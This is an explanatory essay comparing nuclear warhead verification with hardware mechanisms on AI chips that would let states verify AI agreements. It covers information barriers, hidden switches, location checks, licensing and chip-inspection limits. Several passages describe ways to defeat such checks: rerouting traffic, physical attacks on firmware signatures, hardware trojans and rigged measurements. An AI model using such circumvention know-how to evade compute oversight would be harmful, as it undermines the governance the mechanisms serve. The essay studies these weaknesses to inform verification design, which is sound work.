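# Where warhead verification precedents fail for AI chip mechanisms, and which lessons still hold

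## What does it take for rival states to trust a measuring device?

In arms control, verification means checking that parties keep to an agreement. START and New START, which limited the long-range nuclear forces of Washington and Moscow, provided for on-site inspections, but inspectors used radiation detectors only to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues note in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance* that neither treaty provided for measuring a warhead. A future treaty that limits warheads themselves may need such measurements, and American laboratories have spent decades working on equipment for them. Researchers who propose international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) have a related problem, because they want computer chips, or devices attached to them, to report how a rival uses its computing power. They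 often cite nuclear arms control as a precedent.

In a warhead inspection, one state, the host, presents a closed container and declares that it holds a warhead. The other state, the inspector, has to check the declaration. A radiation detector beside the container could do most of the checking, since the energies of the gamma rays depend on the materials inside. But the full reading could also reveal how the host builds its warheads, so the host cannot let the inspector see it. Detectors of the same kind are routinely used on nuclear waste and spent fuel, where there is nothing to hide. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, attribute the whole difficulty to the requirement that the inspector observe nothing sensitive.

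The standard solution is an information barrier, a set of hardware and procedures that takes in the secret measurement and releases only an agreed answer, such as yes or no. *Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001), a paper by a working group from the US weapons complex, distinguishes two ways to produce that answer. An attribute system calculates a physical property, such as the ratio of two isotopes, and reports whether it meets a threshold. A template system compares the reading with one from a known item and reports whether they match.

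Even a one-word answer can leak. Reinhardt and colleagues simulated a toy inspection in which a genuine item contains caesium-137 and a second isotope, either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88, and the host wants to hide which. The two genuine versions give about 1,510 and 1,450 counts per second. Three fakes, with the second isotope missing or in the wrong amount, give 1,020, 1,750 and 1,700. The barrier displays "Valid" if the count falls in an agreed range. Write X for the secret and Y for the display. A perfect barrier would satisfy

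p(X | Y) = p(X),

which means that seeing the display leaves the inspector's estimate of the secret exactly where it was. That requires X and Y to be statistically independent, and here they are not, because the same radiation carries both. An inspector who has already narrowed the options to the genuine cobalt item and the yttrium fake learns the isotope from the word "Valid". The host cannot know what the inspector suspects, so Reinhardt and colleagues measure the leak for the worst case. The secret is worth at most one bit, and with one fairly wide range the display gave away nearly 0.8 of it. A narrower range leaked very little and still told the inspector something useful, though they warn that this result does not carry over to other detectors and items.

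Two more terms describe what each side does before it accepts such a device. Authentication is the inspector's process of gaining what Kouzes and colleagues call "appropriate confidence" that the reported result reflects the true state of the item. Certification is the host's process of assuring itself that the device will not divulge secrets and is fit to operate in its facility. (The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, uses the first word more narrowly, for checks on data rather than equipment.)

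### Who builds it, and who has it last

Either process is fairly straightforward alone. The trouble comes from doing both to one device, and it begins with who supplies it.

In most IAEA inspections, the inspecting side designs and builds the equipment, and the host then has a chance to certify it. When the equipment measures a warhead, the host has to consider every way a foreign device could leak information. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) lists radio emissions, signals on cables and sound. It also lists measurement time, because a device that collects its counts quickly must be measuring a strong source.

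If the host builds the device instead, the inspector has to worry about what Tolk calls a hidden switch, a feature that makes the equipment behave correctly under test but give altered results in real use. Performance testing will not find the switch because it is designed to pass the tests.

Agreeing on a supplier isn't enough to create trust, because whoever is alone with the device after the other side's last check can alter it. Both sides therefore want the final private inspection. In the slides for their talk, MacArthur and colleagues ask "Who gets it last?" and observe that the two parties cannot both have it last.

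The checks each side wants also conflict. An inspector would most like to take the device home and pull it apart. But once the device has measured a warhead, it may hold secret information about it, so the host will not let it leave. Tolk allows removal for testing at any time before the first sensitive measurement, but not after. The host would most like to keep the device under guard and allow only its own trusted staff near it unsupervised, which gives the host the time alone with the device that the inspector fears.

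The host seems to have the stronger position, since it demands total confidence while the inspector demands only "appropriate" confidence. MacArthur and colleagues think two things offset this advantage. Either side can veto the design, and most treaties are reciprocal, so the host on one visit is the inspector on the next.

They also propose a solution in which the two states design the device together and the host certifies several identical copies. The inspector then randomly picks one copy for the inspection and at least one other to take home. The copy used on the warhead stays with the host, and the inspector takes home only copies that have never measured anything. If the host doctors one of ten copies, there is a one in ten chance that the inspector picks it for the inspection. If the host doctors all ten, any copy the inspector takes home will contain evidence of the tampering.

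This argument is good, but it depends on some large conditions. The laboratory has to be able to find the alteration when it examines the device. Each side has to keep watch over the right copies throughout, and MacArthur and colleagues concede that the practicalities of random selection "are not well understood". Testing on site is also awkward, because a realistic test object contains kilograms of weapons-usable material that only the host can supply. MacArthur and colleagues also assume that both states are committed to the agreement, so the argument doesn't cover a host that isn't, which is the kind an inspector would most want to catch.

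Other designs split the device itself between the two sides, rather than splitting up copies of it. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes a barrier in which the host provides the hardware that handles the secret reading and the inspector provides the firmware, the built-in software that runs on it.

All these schemes depend on keeping the device simple. Kouzes and colleagues want minimal functions, full documentation and, if possible, no operating system, and they would accept an older, slower processor to avoid unneeded features. They expect the cost of authentication to rise steeply with the required confidence, and they don't expect confidence ever to reach 100%. After some thirty years of such work, Benz and Tolk's *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (2018) still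 described the double assurance as a challenge, and a harder one when the equipment includes programmable devices.

### Measuring computation instead of plutonium

AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Developers train the largest models on thousands of these chips for months. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the chips as a promising point of control because they are physical objects, whereas anyone can duplicate data and algorithms.

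However, an inspector can learn very little by looking at the chips. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that a visitor to a data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted from prohibited computation. This is why there is interest in chip mechanisms, which are functions in an accelerator, or in hardware attached to it, that report or limit how the accelerator is used. There are five main kinds.

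Usage metering counts the operations a chip performs. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre accelerator, already has such counters, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and firmware can access them.

A chip can produce a signed report of what software it runs by checking the software at start-up and signing a statement with a cryptographic key fixed in the hardware at manufacture. A developer could in principle use such a report to show that it had run a required safety test without handing over the model. The H100 also has such features, but they were designed to protect cloud customers from one another, not to resist an owner who attacks the chip physically.

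In a location check, a server at a known place sends a challenge and the chip signs a reply. Because signals can't travel faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between them. A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) report a rudimentary prototype on H100s and a version that Nvidia is developing for its newer Blackwell chips. They also list ways to cheat, including rerouting traffic and taking over the servers. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed a House committee in March 2026. By July it was likely to go into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), on Senator Banks's office website.

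Under licensing, a chip runs at full speed only while it holds a current licence signed by some authority. One scheme would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance. A draft treaty from November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, includes remote deactivation for cases where nobody can verify compliance.

The last kind leaves the chip unchanged and adds separate monitoring hardware to the data centre, such as power meters or taps on network cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway that would record a hash of all traffic in and out. A hash is a short cryptographic fingerprint of data that doesn't reveal the data itself. An inspector can later demand the original traffic and check that it matches the hash. The gateway is still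 only a design, though Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration model in a few months.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term (needs engineering work but no basic research), requires R&D (plausible but has no working prototype), and speculative.

| Mechanism | An agreement it would serve | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
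|---|---|---|
| Usage metering | A cap on the computation used to train a model | Requires R&D |
| Signed reports | A duty to run agreed safety tests before release | Near-term using commercial features; requires R&D to withstand a state |
| Location checks | Limits on which countries may hold advanced chips | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
| Licences | A halt to large training runs that an authority can enforce | Requires R&D; remote disablement also politically speculative |
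| Separate monitoring hardware | A ban on undeclared work in known data centres | Network taps not rated separately; power monitoring deployable for coarse detection; a monitoring processor in a sealed enclosure requires R&D |

These are one author's readings of the literature, not test results. The entry for location checks may already be a little cautious, given Nvidia's work. Still, other assessments agree with the general finding that the mechanisms a treaty would most need are mostly the least mature. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect both on-chip and separate devices to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, of which seven include on-site inspectors and only four include on-chip verification.

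The roles in warhead verification carry over fairly easily to AI chips. The host is now the state or company that runs the data centre, which many AI papers call the prover, and the inspector becomes the verifier. The host declares a workload, such as a training run of a certain size, instead of a container. The secrets are model weights, code and data. Cankaya and colleagues hold their gateway to the same two requirements as an information barrier: the host must not be able to smuggle significant amounts of information past it, and the inspector must not be able to extract the host's proprietary information through it. They certify the gateway by letting the host observe every bit that goes to the inspector. One difference is that a warhead detector is separate from the warhead, whereas a meter built into an accelerator is part of the object it measures, and the host possesses that object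 every day.

Five differences between warhead and AI chip verification could undo the precedent, though they may matter less than they seem to. First, Kouzes and colleagues could ask for an old, plain processor, while an H100 has 80 billion transistors. Second, a warhead inspection needs a handful of devices, while Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Third, chip makers may bring out new generations during the two to five years that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows for producing chips with stronger security and getting them into general use. Fourth, private companies design, manufacture and operate most AI chips, whereas the warhead detectors came out of government programmes. Fifth, anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them like any other file, whereas a warhead's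 design is embodied in a guarded object.

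## What did warhead verification achieve in practice?

"Nuclear verification" covers three kinds of work. Inspectors visited missile bases under treaties, laboratories built devices for measuring warheads, and officials and scientists acted out inspections, usually with mock weapons. Only the treaty inspections were binding, and they didn't involve measuring warheads. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, found that nobody had yet used any of the warhead-measuring systems under a treaty.

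### What treaty inspectors counted

The treaties between Washington and Moscow were meant to keep either side from gaining the ability to win with a surprise attack. That ability depends on missiles, submarines and bombers, so the negotiators limited those. They left out stored warheads and used counting rules for deployed ones.

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and inspectors visited missile bases and the sites where the missiles were destroyed. START, in force from 1994, had a 74-page inspection protocol. New START, signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. To check the number of warheads declared for a missile, inspectors counted its reentry vehicles (the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere), which the host had covered. New START expired in February 2026 and nothing has replaced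 it.

These inspections were an achievement, since each side let its rival's officers into some of its most sensitive bases. But the inspectors never had to establish what was inside a cone.

### Measuring weapons without a barrier

American officials learned early why going further would be hard. In 1967 they ran Field Test 34, a rehearsal of how Soviet inspectors might watch the destruction of American weapons. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2010) reconstruct the test from its final report in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. The inspectors, nearly all of them serving officers, examined 40 real weapons and 32 fakes. At the lowest level of access, they saw the outside of a weapon and learned its weight. At the highest, they also saw X-ray plates.

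| Level of access | Correct judgements of real or fake | Classified facts exposed during the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 48% | 34 |
| 2 | 68% | 41 |
| 3 | 75% | 60 |
| 4 (highest) | 80% | 112 |

The lowest level of access was useless, because an inspector who called every weapon real would have been right about 56% of the time. At the highest level, inspectors got one weapon in five wrong, and the host exposed 112 secrets. The organisers did not try to hide anything, so a careful host would reveal less, but according to the final report, this would leave inspectors with very little confidence.

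The test also showed that catching fraud depends heavily on who controls the equipment. The organisers rigged 187 measurements of uranium and plutonium, for example by remotely changing an instrument's readout. The inspectors caught seven, mostly because the rigged equipment broke down or laboratory staff made mistakes. A team of three professional scientists did all the work themselves, but in the host's laboratory, and caught none of the twelve frauds they faced.

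Cliff and colleagues point out that a detection rate of 4% still gives a 56% chance of catching at least one of twenty frauds. That calculation assumes each fraud has an independent chance of being detected. If detection depends on the host's equipment failing, a host that has fixed its equipment is much less likely to be caught. The evasions did become more effective as the test went on.

Foreign scientists first took radiation readings from an operational warhead in July 1989, when the Soviet Union invited five Americans aboard the cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea. They placed their own detector about 70 centimetres from the centre of a warhead, ran it for some 20 minutes and kept the full gamma-ray spectrum, which clearly showed uranium-235 and plutonium-239. This was the clearest measurement of a real warhead by outsiders, and it used no information barrier. According to Cliff and colleagues,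 most analysts think the reading revealed no sensitive design information. The leader of the American team suggested that the Soviets deliberately allowed only one reading, because a series at different distances could have exposed the warhead's internal layout. The scientists came through a private organisation rather than under a treaty, against the wishes of their own government, and there was no follow-up.

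### One measurement behind a barrier

The two kinds of barrier described earlier, attribute systems and template systems, have different weaknesses. In an attribute system, the two sides have to agree on a range of acceptable values. A narrow range reveals more about the weapon, while a wide one makes it easier for the host to pass off a fake made from other radioactive material. Template systems avoid this tradeoff, but someone first has to establish that the reference item is genuine. Mayhew and colleagues mention picking it at random from the declared stockpile, which works only if most of the stockpile is real. The device also has to store the secret template between measurements, whereas an attribute system can erase everything after displaying the result.

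The best-documented attribute system is the AVNG. VNIIEF, a Russian weapons laboratory in the closed city of Sarov, built it under contract to Los Alamos in the United States and demonstrated it to Russian and American observers in June 2009. To start a measurement, staff load a container of plutonium into the measuring chamber and close the door. The apparatus stands in a room shielded against radio signals. *AVNG System Demonstration* explains that this shielding prevents accidental leaks.

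One detector then records the energies of the gamma rays. Plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 emit different energies, so the software can work out the ratio of the second to the first, r. A second detector counts neutrons. Plutonium-240 splits spontaneously and releases neutrons in small bursts, and the pattern of near-simultaneous counts gives its mass, m. Leaving out the minor isotopes, the total mass of plutonium is

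M = m(1 + 1/r).

Suppose that the ratio r is 0.06 and m is 170 grams, which makes the mass M about 3 kilograms. The software checks whether the item meets the thresholds in *AVNG system objectives and concept*, which require that plutonium is present, the ratio is below 0.1 (which marks it as weapons-grade), and the mass is above 2 kilograms. The item passes all three tests, so the inspector sees green rather than red. The inspector never sees the ratio or the mass, and an item with 4 kilograms would have produced the same display.

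The AVNG also had an open mode, in which it measured unclassified plutonium and displayed everything its detectors collected. An inspector could use this to check that the lights agreed with the data. This check doesn't rule out a hidden switch, since a rigged device would behave correctly in open mode. Three green lights also show only that the container holds more than 2 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, not that it holds a warhead.

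### The Trilateral Initiative

The AVNG's design came out of the Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked from 1996 to 2002 on placing surplus weapons plutonium under international inspection. The governments considered four levels of verification. The two most ambitious would have confirmed that items were warheads or warhead parts, or tracked warheads from the moment they left their missiles. The governments judged that these put too much secret information at risk and chose a lower level, at which the IAEA would accept classified forms of plutonium without trying to establish that they came from weapons. So even the project that AI writers could most naturally cite as a precedent was not designed to identify warheads.

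Within that limit, the technical work went well. The participants reviewed every available measurement method, found that all would reveal secrets if inspectors saw the raw data, and chose the three attributes that the AVNG later measured. They built and demonstrated a prototype. Their working group reported finding "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the verification.

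That verdict was too generous, because the Initiative ended without settling how the IAEA could be sure nobody had tampered with its equipment. Cliff and colleagues report that the working group considered two options. The IAEA could build the system and let the states review it, which might take 18 months, or the states could build several copies and let the IAEA take one away to examine. The group preferred the second option but never implemented it. It also did not decide what would happen if an item failed the test.

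The Trilateral Initiative ended mainly for political reasons. The United States wanted to submit whole pits (the plutonium cores of warheads), while Russia wanted to melt its pits into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the IAEA asked Moscow for approval to negotiate an agreement but didn't get it. New governments in both countries had other priorities, and a separate plutonium agreement in 2000 had already drawn attention away.

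Engineers kept working on the verification system for years after the Initiative ended. *AVNG* (Smith and MacArthur 2019), a short annotated bibliography, records that all three parties took part in the initial design, while the United States paid for the final system and VNIIEF built it. By the time it worked, the Initiative had been over for seven years and there was no agreement under which to use it.

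American experts had meanwhile shown a similar system to Russian visitors. *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts* dates the event to August 2001 and describes the item inside as classified plutonium, which makes this one of the closest attempts to test an information barrier on a real weapon part. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* reports that the Russian delegation chose which sample the Americans should measure again, and that the Americans showed the system shutting down when anyone tried to breach the barrier. These were useful tests of secrecy, but they did less for authentication because the hosts had built the equipment and kept it at their own site.

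### The Trusted Processor

VNIITF, Russia's other main weapons laboratory, tried to make the computer inside the barrier trustworthy, working with Keith Tolk of Sandia National Laboratories, whose account of the hidden switch appeared earlier. In *Trusted Processor* (2007), Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues split the hidden-switch problem into a concealed function that alters the result and a concealed channel through which someone turns it on.

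Kryukov and colleagues thought the channel was manageable with shielding, tamper detectors and electronic noise to drown out any signal. They also claimed that inspectors with complete documentation would be certain to find any switch in the software, because they could read the program one processor instruction at a time. Hardware was harder to check. No accessible document shows how the silicon inside a chip is actually laid out, so documentation can't prove that the chip has no switch.

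To reduce the risk, they would buy ordinary components on the open market from several makers, so that neither state could easily arrange for a doctored one. They would use only two-layer circuit boards, on which an inspector can see every connection without X-rays. The processor would take a fixed time to deliver each result, which closes the leak through measurement time that Tolk had described, and would erase its sensitive data afterwards.

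Kryukov and colleagues ruled out a standard industrial computer board because it needed an operating system and had too many layers to inspect. A general-purpose microprocessor would have added supporting chips that the task didn't need. They preferred a digital signal processor, a chip specialised for handling measurements, and asked for at least 100 million arithmetic operations per second. They concluded that complete off-the-shelf computers were unsuitable and that the device would need to be specially developed. Their presentation contained requirements and a block diagram but no results from weapons, and in 2007 no treaty required such a processor.

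### The UK–Norway Initiative

In 2007 the United Kingdom's Atomic Weapons Establishment and four Norwegian research institutes began to design an information barrier together. The United Kingdom has nuclear weapons and Norway doesn't, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits the spread of weapons knowledge, so the partners used no sensitive information at any point. In the first exercises they swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed hosts, "Torland", and Britons playing the inspectors from "Luvania". A cobalt-60 source stood in for plutonium.

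The inspectors visited a Norwegian nuclear site in December 2008 to negotiate procedures. They returned in June 2009 to track one mock bomb through a dismantlement they could not see. They searched the rooms beforehand, sealed containers, and checked everyone who went in or out. They also used the barrier four times, and it gave the correct result each time. The inspectors reported high confidence that the declared object had passed through the whole process.

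The inspectors were less sure that the item was the bomb the host said it was. The barrier could detect only that the isotope was present, and the inspectors asked for more documents about the weapon's history. The hosts also didn't try to cheat, and authenticating the equipment was too difficult to include in the exercise, so the players only pretended to do it. At one point the hosts lost control of the measurements because a misunderstanding let the inspectors take readings that host staff were supposed to take.

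A further exercise in December 2010, at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, went less smoothly. Britain hosted this time, with instructions to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the Norwegian inspectors received no plans of the building and that the host wouldn't discuss how the weapon container was made. The inspectors couldn't judge whether someone could defeat their seals or fool the detector. Fire and explosives rules cut into their time and made it harder to talk to one another. They left without a complete picture of the facility or a workable inspection strategy.

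The two exercises had different tasks, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that much of the "high confidence" in 2009 came from the host's helpfulness rather than from the equipment. Norway and the United Kingdom similarly concluded that only agreed, unambiguous procedures can protect either side from a change in the other's behaviour.

The barrier improved. In 2012 the partners tested it on plutonium samples of a few hundred grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, then modified it and tested the new version on standard samples in 2014. By 2015 it could confirm weapons-grade plutonium "in a laboratory environment", but the partners were still working out how to interpret a result from an unknown item in a working facility. Cliff and colleagues had noticed another gap in the earlier version. The sensor always receives the full secret signal, and someone could copy or alter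 it before it reaches the barrier.

The Initiative stayed a demonstration because the partners had meant it as one. They wanted to learn whether a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them could design such a device together, and they showed that they could. They continued the work with the United States and Sweden from 2015 to 2019.

### Certifying and authenticating at once

The Trilateral working group preferred to have several copies, with one for the inspector to take away. This is the core of the Los Alamos proposal described earlier. In the full procedure, which MacArthur and colleagues set out in 2012, both sides also test the chosen copy together in the host's facility before they use it.

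They listed the design principles each side would want and found the lists almost identical. Both sides want a simple, modular, fully documented device with no unnecessary functions. This is encouraging because it means the conflict is mostly about custody and access, not what to build.

The procedure itself was never put into practice. MacArthur and colleagues counted the AVNG as only a partial demonstration of joint development. They knew of no comprehensive study of which tests a host could allow on site, and suggested an electronic generator that imitates the detectors' signals, which would test everything except the detectors. Twelve years later, *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, by engineers at Sandia, still called trust in the measuring system "a major challenge". In its design, each side also supplies its own module for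 communicating the result, so neither has to rely on the other's display. Mayhew and colleagues also see promise in zero-knowledge protocols, which aim to prove that an item is a warhead while revealing nothing else, but note that the protocols' complexity could hinder practical use.

### What made the work possible

The precedent is therefore a set of partly successful experiments. They showed that a device can turn a secret measurement into a safe answer, and that rival laboratories can build one together. They didn't show that an inspector can rely on the answer when the host is trying to cheat. Even the partial success depended on conditions that the people involved could mostly take for granted:

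- There were few items to check. In the UK–Norway scenario the host had declared ten bombs, and the inspectors followed one. The Trilateral group planned for larger stores, but only by sampling them, with the loss of about 1% of the stock as its informal yardstick for a serious violation.
- The devices were simple and did one job. Their designers could reject a component because an inspector wouldn't be able to see all of its wiring.
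- State laboratories did the work on both sides. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, included staff from two American and two Russian state institutes as well as the IAEA. These people already worked with plutonium and answered to the governments that would sign any agreement.
- The partners had time. Thirteen years passed between the start of the Trilateral Initiative and the AVNG demonstration, and the British and Norwegians had been working for eight when they described their barrier as a laboratory device.
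- The object didn't change. Half of any quantity of plutonium-239 is still there after 24,000 years, and the isotope threshold that the Trilateral group chose was still the right one when the AVNG was finally running.
- The hosts usually wanted the inspection to succeed. Field Test 34 was the exception, and its inspectors missed 180 of the 187 rigged measurements.

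## Can an AI chip be checked for hidden functions as thoroughly as a simple processor?

Designers of warhead detectors wanted simple electronics but often ended up with something more complicated. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, list the computers inside eight prototype information barriers, including two of their own. One American system ran Windows XP. Another used four computers to collect data and a fifth to combine it. Kütt and Glaser's first prototype ran Linux on a processor with a proprietary design, but for their second they used a computer from the early 1980s.

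### A warhead detector built from an Apple IIe

The Apple IIe home computer runs on the 6502, a processor from the 1970s. The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, the electrical switches that make up a chip, which leaves very little room for hidden software. Its age also helps, because a saboteur trying to fool the detector would have had to plant a hidden function in the processor decades before anyone designed the detector.

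The 6502 is also unusually well understood. The original design files are not available, but enthusiasts took high-resolution photographs of the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a copy from separate transistors. This gives inspectors a reference that neither government supplied. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Kütt said that scientists "can literally check every transistor". The current manufacturer estimates that as many as ten billion may have been produced, so both sides could easily buy their own chips.

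The detector uses the template method. When a gamma ray hits a crystal of sodium iodide, the crystal gives off a flash, and a sensor turns the flash into an electrical pulse whose height depends on the gamma ray's energy. The 6502 sorts 262,144 pulses into 256 energy channels, which takes two to three minutes at a realistic count rate, and then merges the channels into twelve broad bins. It compares the count in each bin, Mᵢ, with the count from the reference item, Tᵢ:

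χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

A genuine item gives a low value because the two sets of counts differ only by chance. The device accepts the item if the value falls below a threshold the two sides have negotiated.

In the laboratory test, cobalt-60 stood in for the genuine warhead, and the same cobalt with a weak caesium-137 source added stood in for the fake. Kütt and Glaser measured each 150 times, and the χ² values clearly distinguished the two. The whole program took up about 4,000 bytes, roughly two typed pages, so an inspector could read all of it.

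This shows that a very primitive processor can do the calculations, but not that an inspector can trust the detector. Kütt and Glaser never measured a weapon. They also left for later work how an inspector would confirm that a particular 6502 is genuine, though they suggested comparing it with the known design under an X-ray microscope or proving its age. Age matters because factories still make the 6502, and the chip's old design doesn't ensure that a recently made copy is free of hidden functions.

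The argument from age also applies only to the computer. Kütt and Glaser had to design two new circuit cards, one to supply the sensor with high voltage and one to amplify and digitise its pulses. A host who wanted a false reading might do better to alter those cards than the 6502.

### Nineteen million times as many transistors

An H100 has 80 billion transistors, almost 19 million times as many as the 6502. An inspector who checked one transistor per second would finish the 6502 in about 70 minutes and the H100 in about 2,500 years.

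The comparison with a simple processor is a bit unfair, because an AI chip consists largely of the same circuits repeated many times. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) counts 192 copies of the main computing unit in Nvidia's Blackwell chip. Once an inspector understands one copy, software can compare the rest with it. However, an attacker might alter only one copy, so the inspector still needs images of them all.

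AI chips are also harder to image. The original 6502 had features about 8 micrometres wide, which an ordinary microscope can show. The smallest features on current accelerators are much smaller than a wavelength of visible light, so a laboratory needs X-rays or an electron microscope. An electron microscope shows only the surface, so the laboratory has to strip the chip layer by layer, which destroys it.

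The 6502 measures 3.9 by 4.3 millimetres, so an image of it with one pixel per micrometre has about 17 million pixels, similar to a photograph from an ordinary camera. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) uses 820 square millimetres as the area of an accelerator chip. At 5 nanometres per pixel, an image of one layer of that chip would have about 33 trillion pixels. A microscope that recorded 10 million pixels per second would take roughly 38 days to image that layer, and a modern chip has more than ten layers of wiring. A state could run many microscopes in parallel, so imaging a few chips looks possible but expensive.

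Interpreting the images may be the bigger problem. Suppose the software comparing them with the design wrongly flags one transistor in a billion. Checking a 6502 would almost never produce a false alarm, but checking an H100 would produce about 80, and someone would have to investigate each one. A more tolerant setting would reduce the false alarms but miss more small alterations, the kind an attacker would probably make. Some hardware trojans, hidden malicious changes made during design or manufacture, do not show up in ordinary imaging at all.

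### Proving that a device does nothing else

Images are useful only if the inspector has a trustworthy design to compare them with. Sandia National Laboratories and the Atomic Weapons Establishment worked on this problem for treaty equipment. Brotz and Hymel (2016), in *Framework for Evaluating Authentication Methods for Treaty-Related Processor Systems*, started from the view that the processor is often the most complex part of a verification device, and so may be the hardest to authenticate. In slides from the same year, Brotz, Hymel and colleagues (2016), in *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems*, set out what an inspector has to establish:

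- The hardware design and the program meet the agreed requirements and do nothing else.
- No step between the design and the finished product has added unwanted functions.
- The finished device is equivalent to the design that the inspector checked.
- Nothing alters the device's functions while it is in operation.

Testing can show that a device does what it should. Showing that it does nothing else is harder, because no test can cover everything a complicated device might do.

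Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* describes how an inspector could check a simple processor for hidden functions. The two sides first agree on a complete set of functions. The inspector then checks the circuit diagram against that set, the list of electrical connections against the verified diagram, and the physical layout against the verified list.

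Some of these comparisons are exact. A computer can check that the program loaded on a device matches an approved copy, bit for bit, with very little uncertainty. But exact comparison is impossible when the form changes, for example when a compiler turns source code into machine code. The inspector then needs a functional comparison to determine whether the two versions do the same job. Brotz expects such comparisons to leave some doubt, and writes that many of the tools for them are "an area of research or non-existent". He proposes testing each tool on both faithful and deliberately altered versions of a design and counting how many it classifies correctly.

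Lawfare's annotated bibliography *Trusted Hardware and Software* finds that computer security more broadly also has no generally accepted way for manufacturers to show sceptical customers that their products are trustworthy. The procedure that the weapons laboratories can offer chip inspectors is therefore sensible but unproven.

Almost every step of the procedure is harder for an accelerator. Design software turns a description of the chip into a layout, so the inspector must either trust that software or check its output at each stage. Firmware can also change after the inspection. Petrie and Aarne report that Nvidia's chips each have 10 to 40 small control processors, and that one system built on them can reach everything on the chip. Such chips normally accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, but a physical attack can sometimes defeat the signature check.

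According to the Information Sciences Institute's *BRACE*, makers of programmable chips commonly leave undisclosed functions in them for self-testing, to save money or to conceal faults, and attackers can exploit these functions. A ban on undocumented functions would therefore exclude many chips that nobody has tampered with.

Analogue circuits pose a different problem because their behaviour depends on voltage and temperature, so a logic diagram doesn't fully describe it. An accelerator also needs stacks of memory chips and networking parts, often from other manufacturers. Even an inspector who managed to clear the main chip would have to check those parts separately.

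### Trusting only a small part

A good counterargument is that the inspector doesn't need to trust the whole accelerator. The trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure, could be much smaller. The inspector could then examine those parts more closely than anyone could examine all 80 billion transistors.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block performs a simple but essential operation, such as sending data left or right, only while it has a positive usage allowance. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on.

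To raise the allowance, the block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to an outside authority. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance. The allowance then falls by one with each operation until it runs out and the block stops. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The block holds no secret key that could be stolen, because checking a signature requires only the authority's public key.

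A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, about nine times as many as the 6502 processor. Ten thousand blocks would take up around 0.5% of an H100. If the blocks are identical, the inspector has to understand only one design of manageable size. Having many blocks also helps because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging neighboring circuits.

But the inspection still has to cover the rest of the chip, because an attacker might find a way to run computations along paths that no block controls. Petrie proposes auditing the chip's physical layout to confirm that several blocks control every path. To catch changes made in the factory, he would also take apart and image a sample of finished chips. The audit is easier than searching for every possible hidden function, because the inspector only has to trace where data can go.

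Petrie also recommends mixing several block designs, so that a flaw in one wouldn't unlock everything. Some would work without random number generators, whose integrity is hard to verify. Mixing designs makes the chip harder to break but gives the inspector more to check.

Two further limits matter for treaties. First, the main adversary Petrie considers is a secret private project with a billion dollars. He treats a state, which may have helped make the chip, as the more ambitious case. Second, the blocks can only stop unlicensed use. They can't show what a licensed chip is computing, so they would be better suited to enforcing a halt than to checking what developers train.

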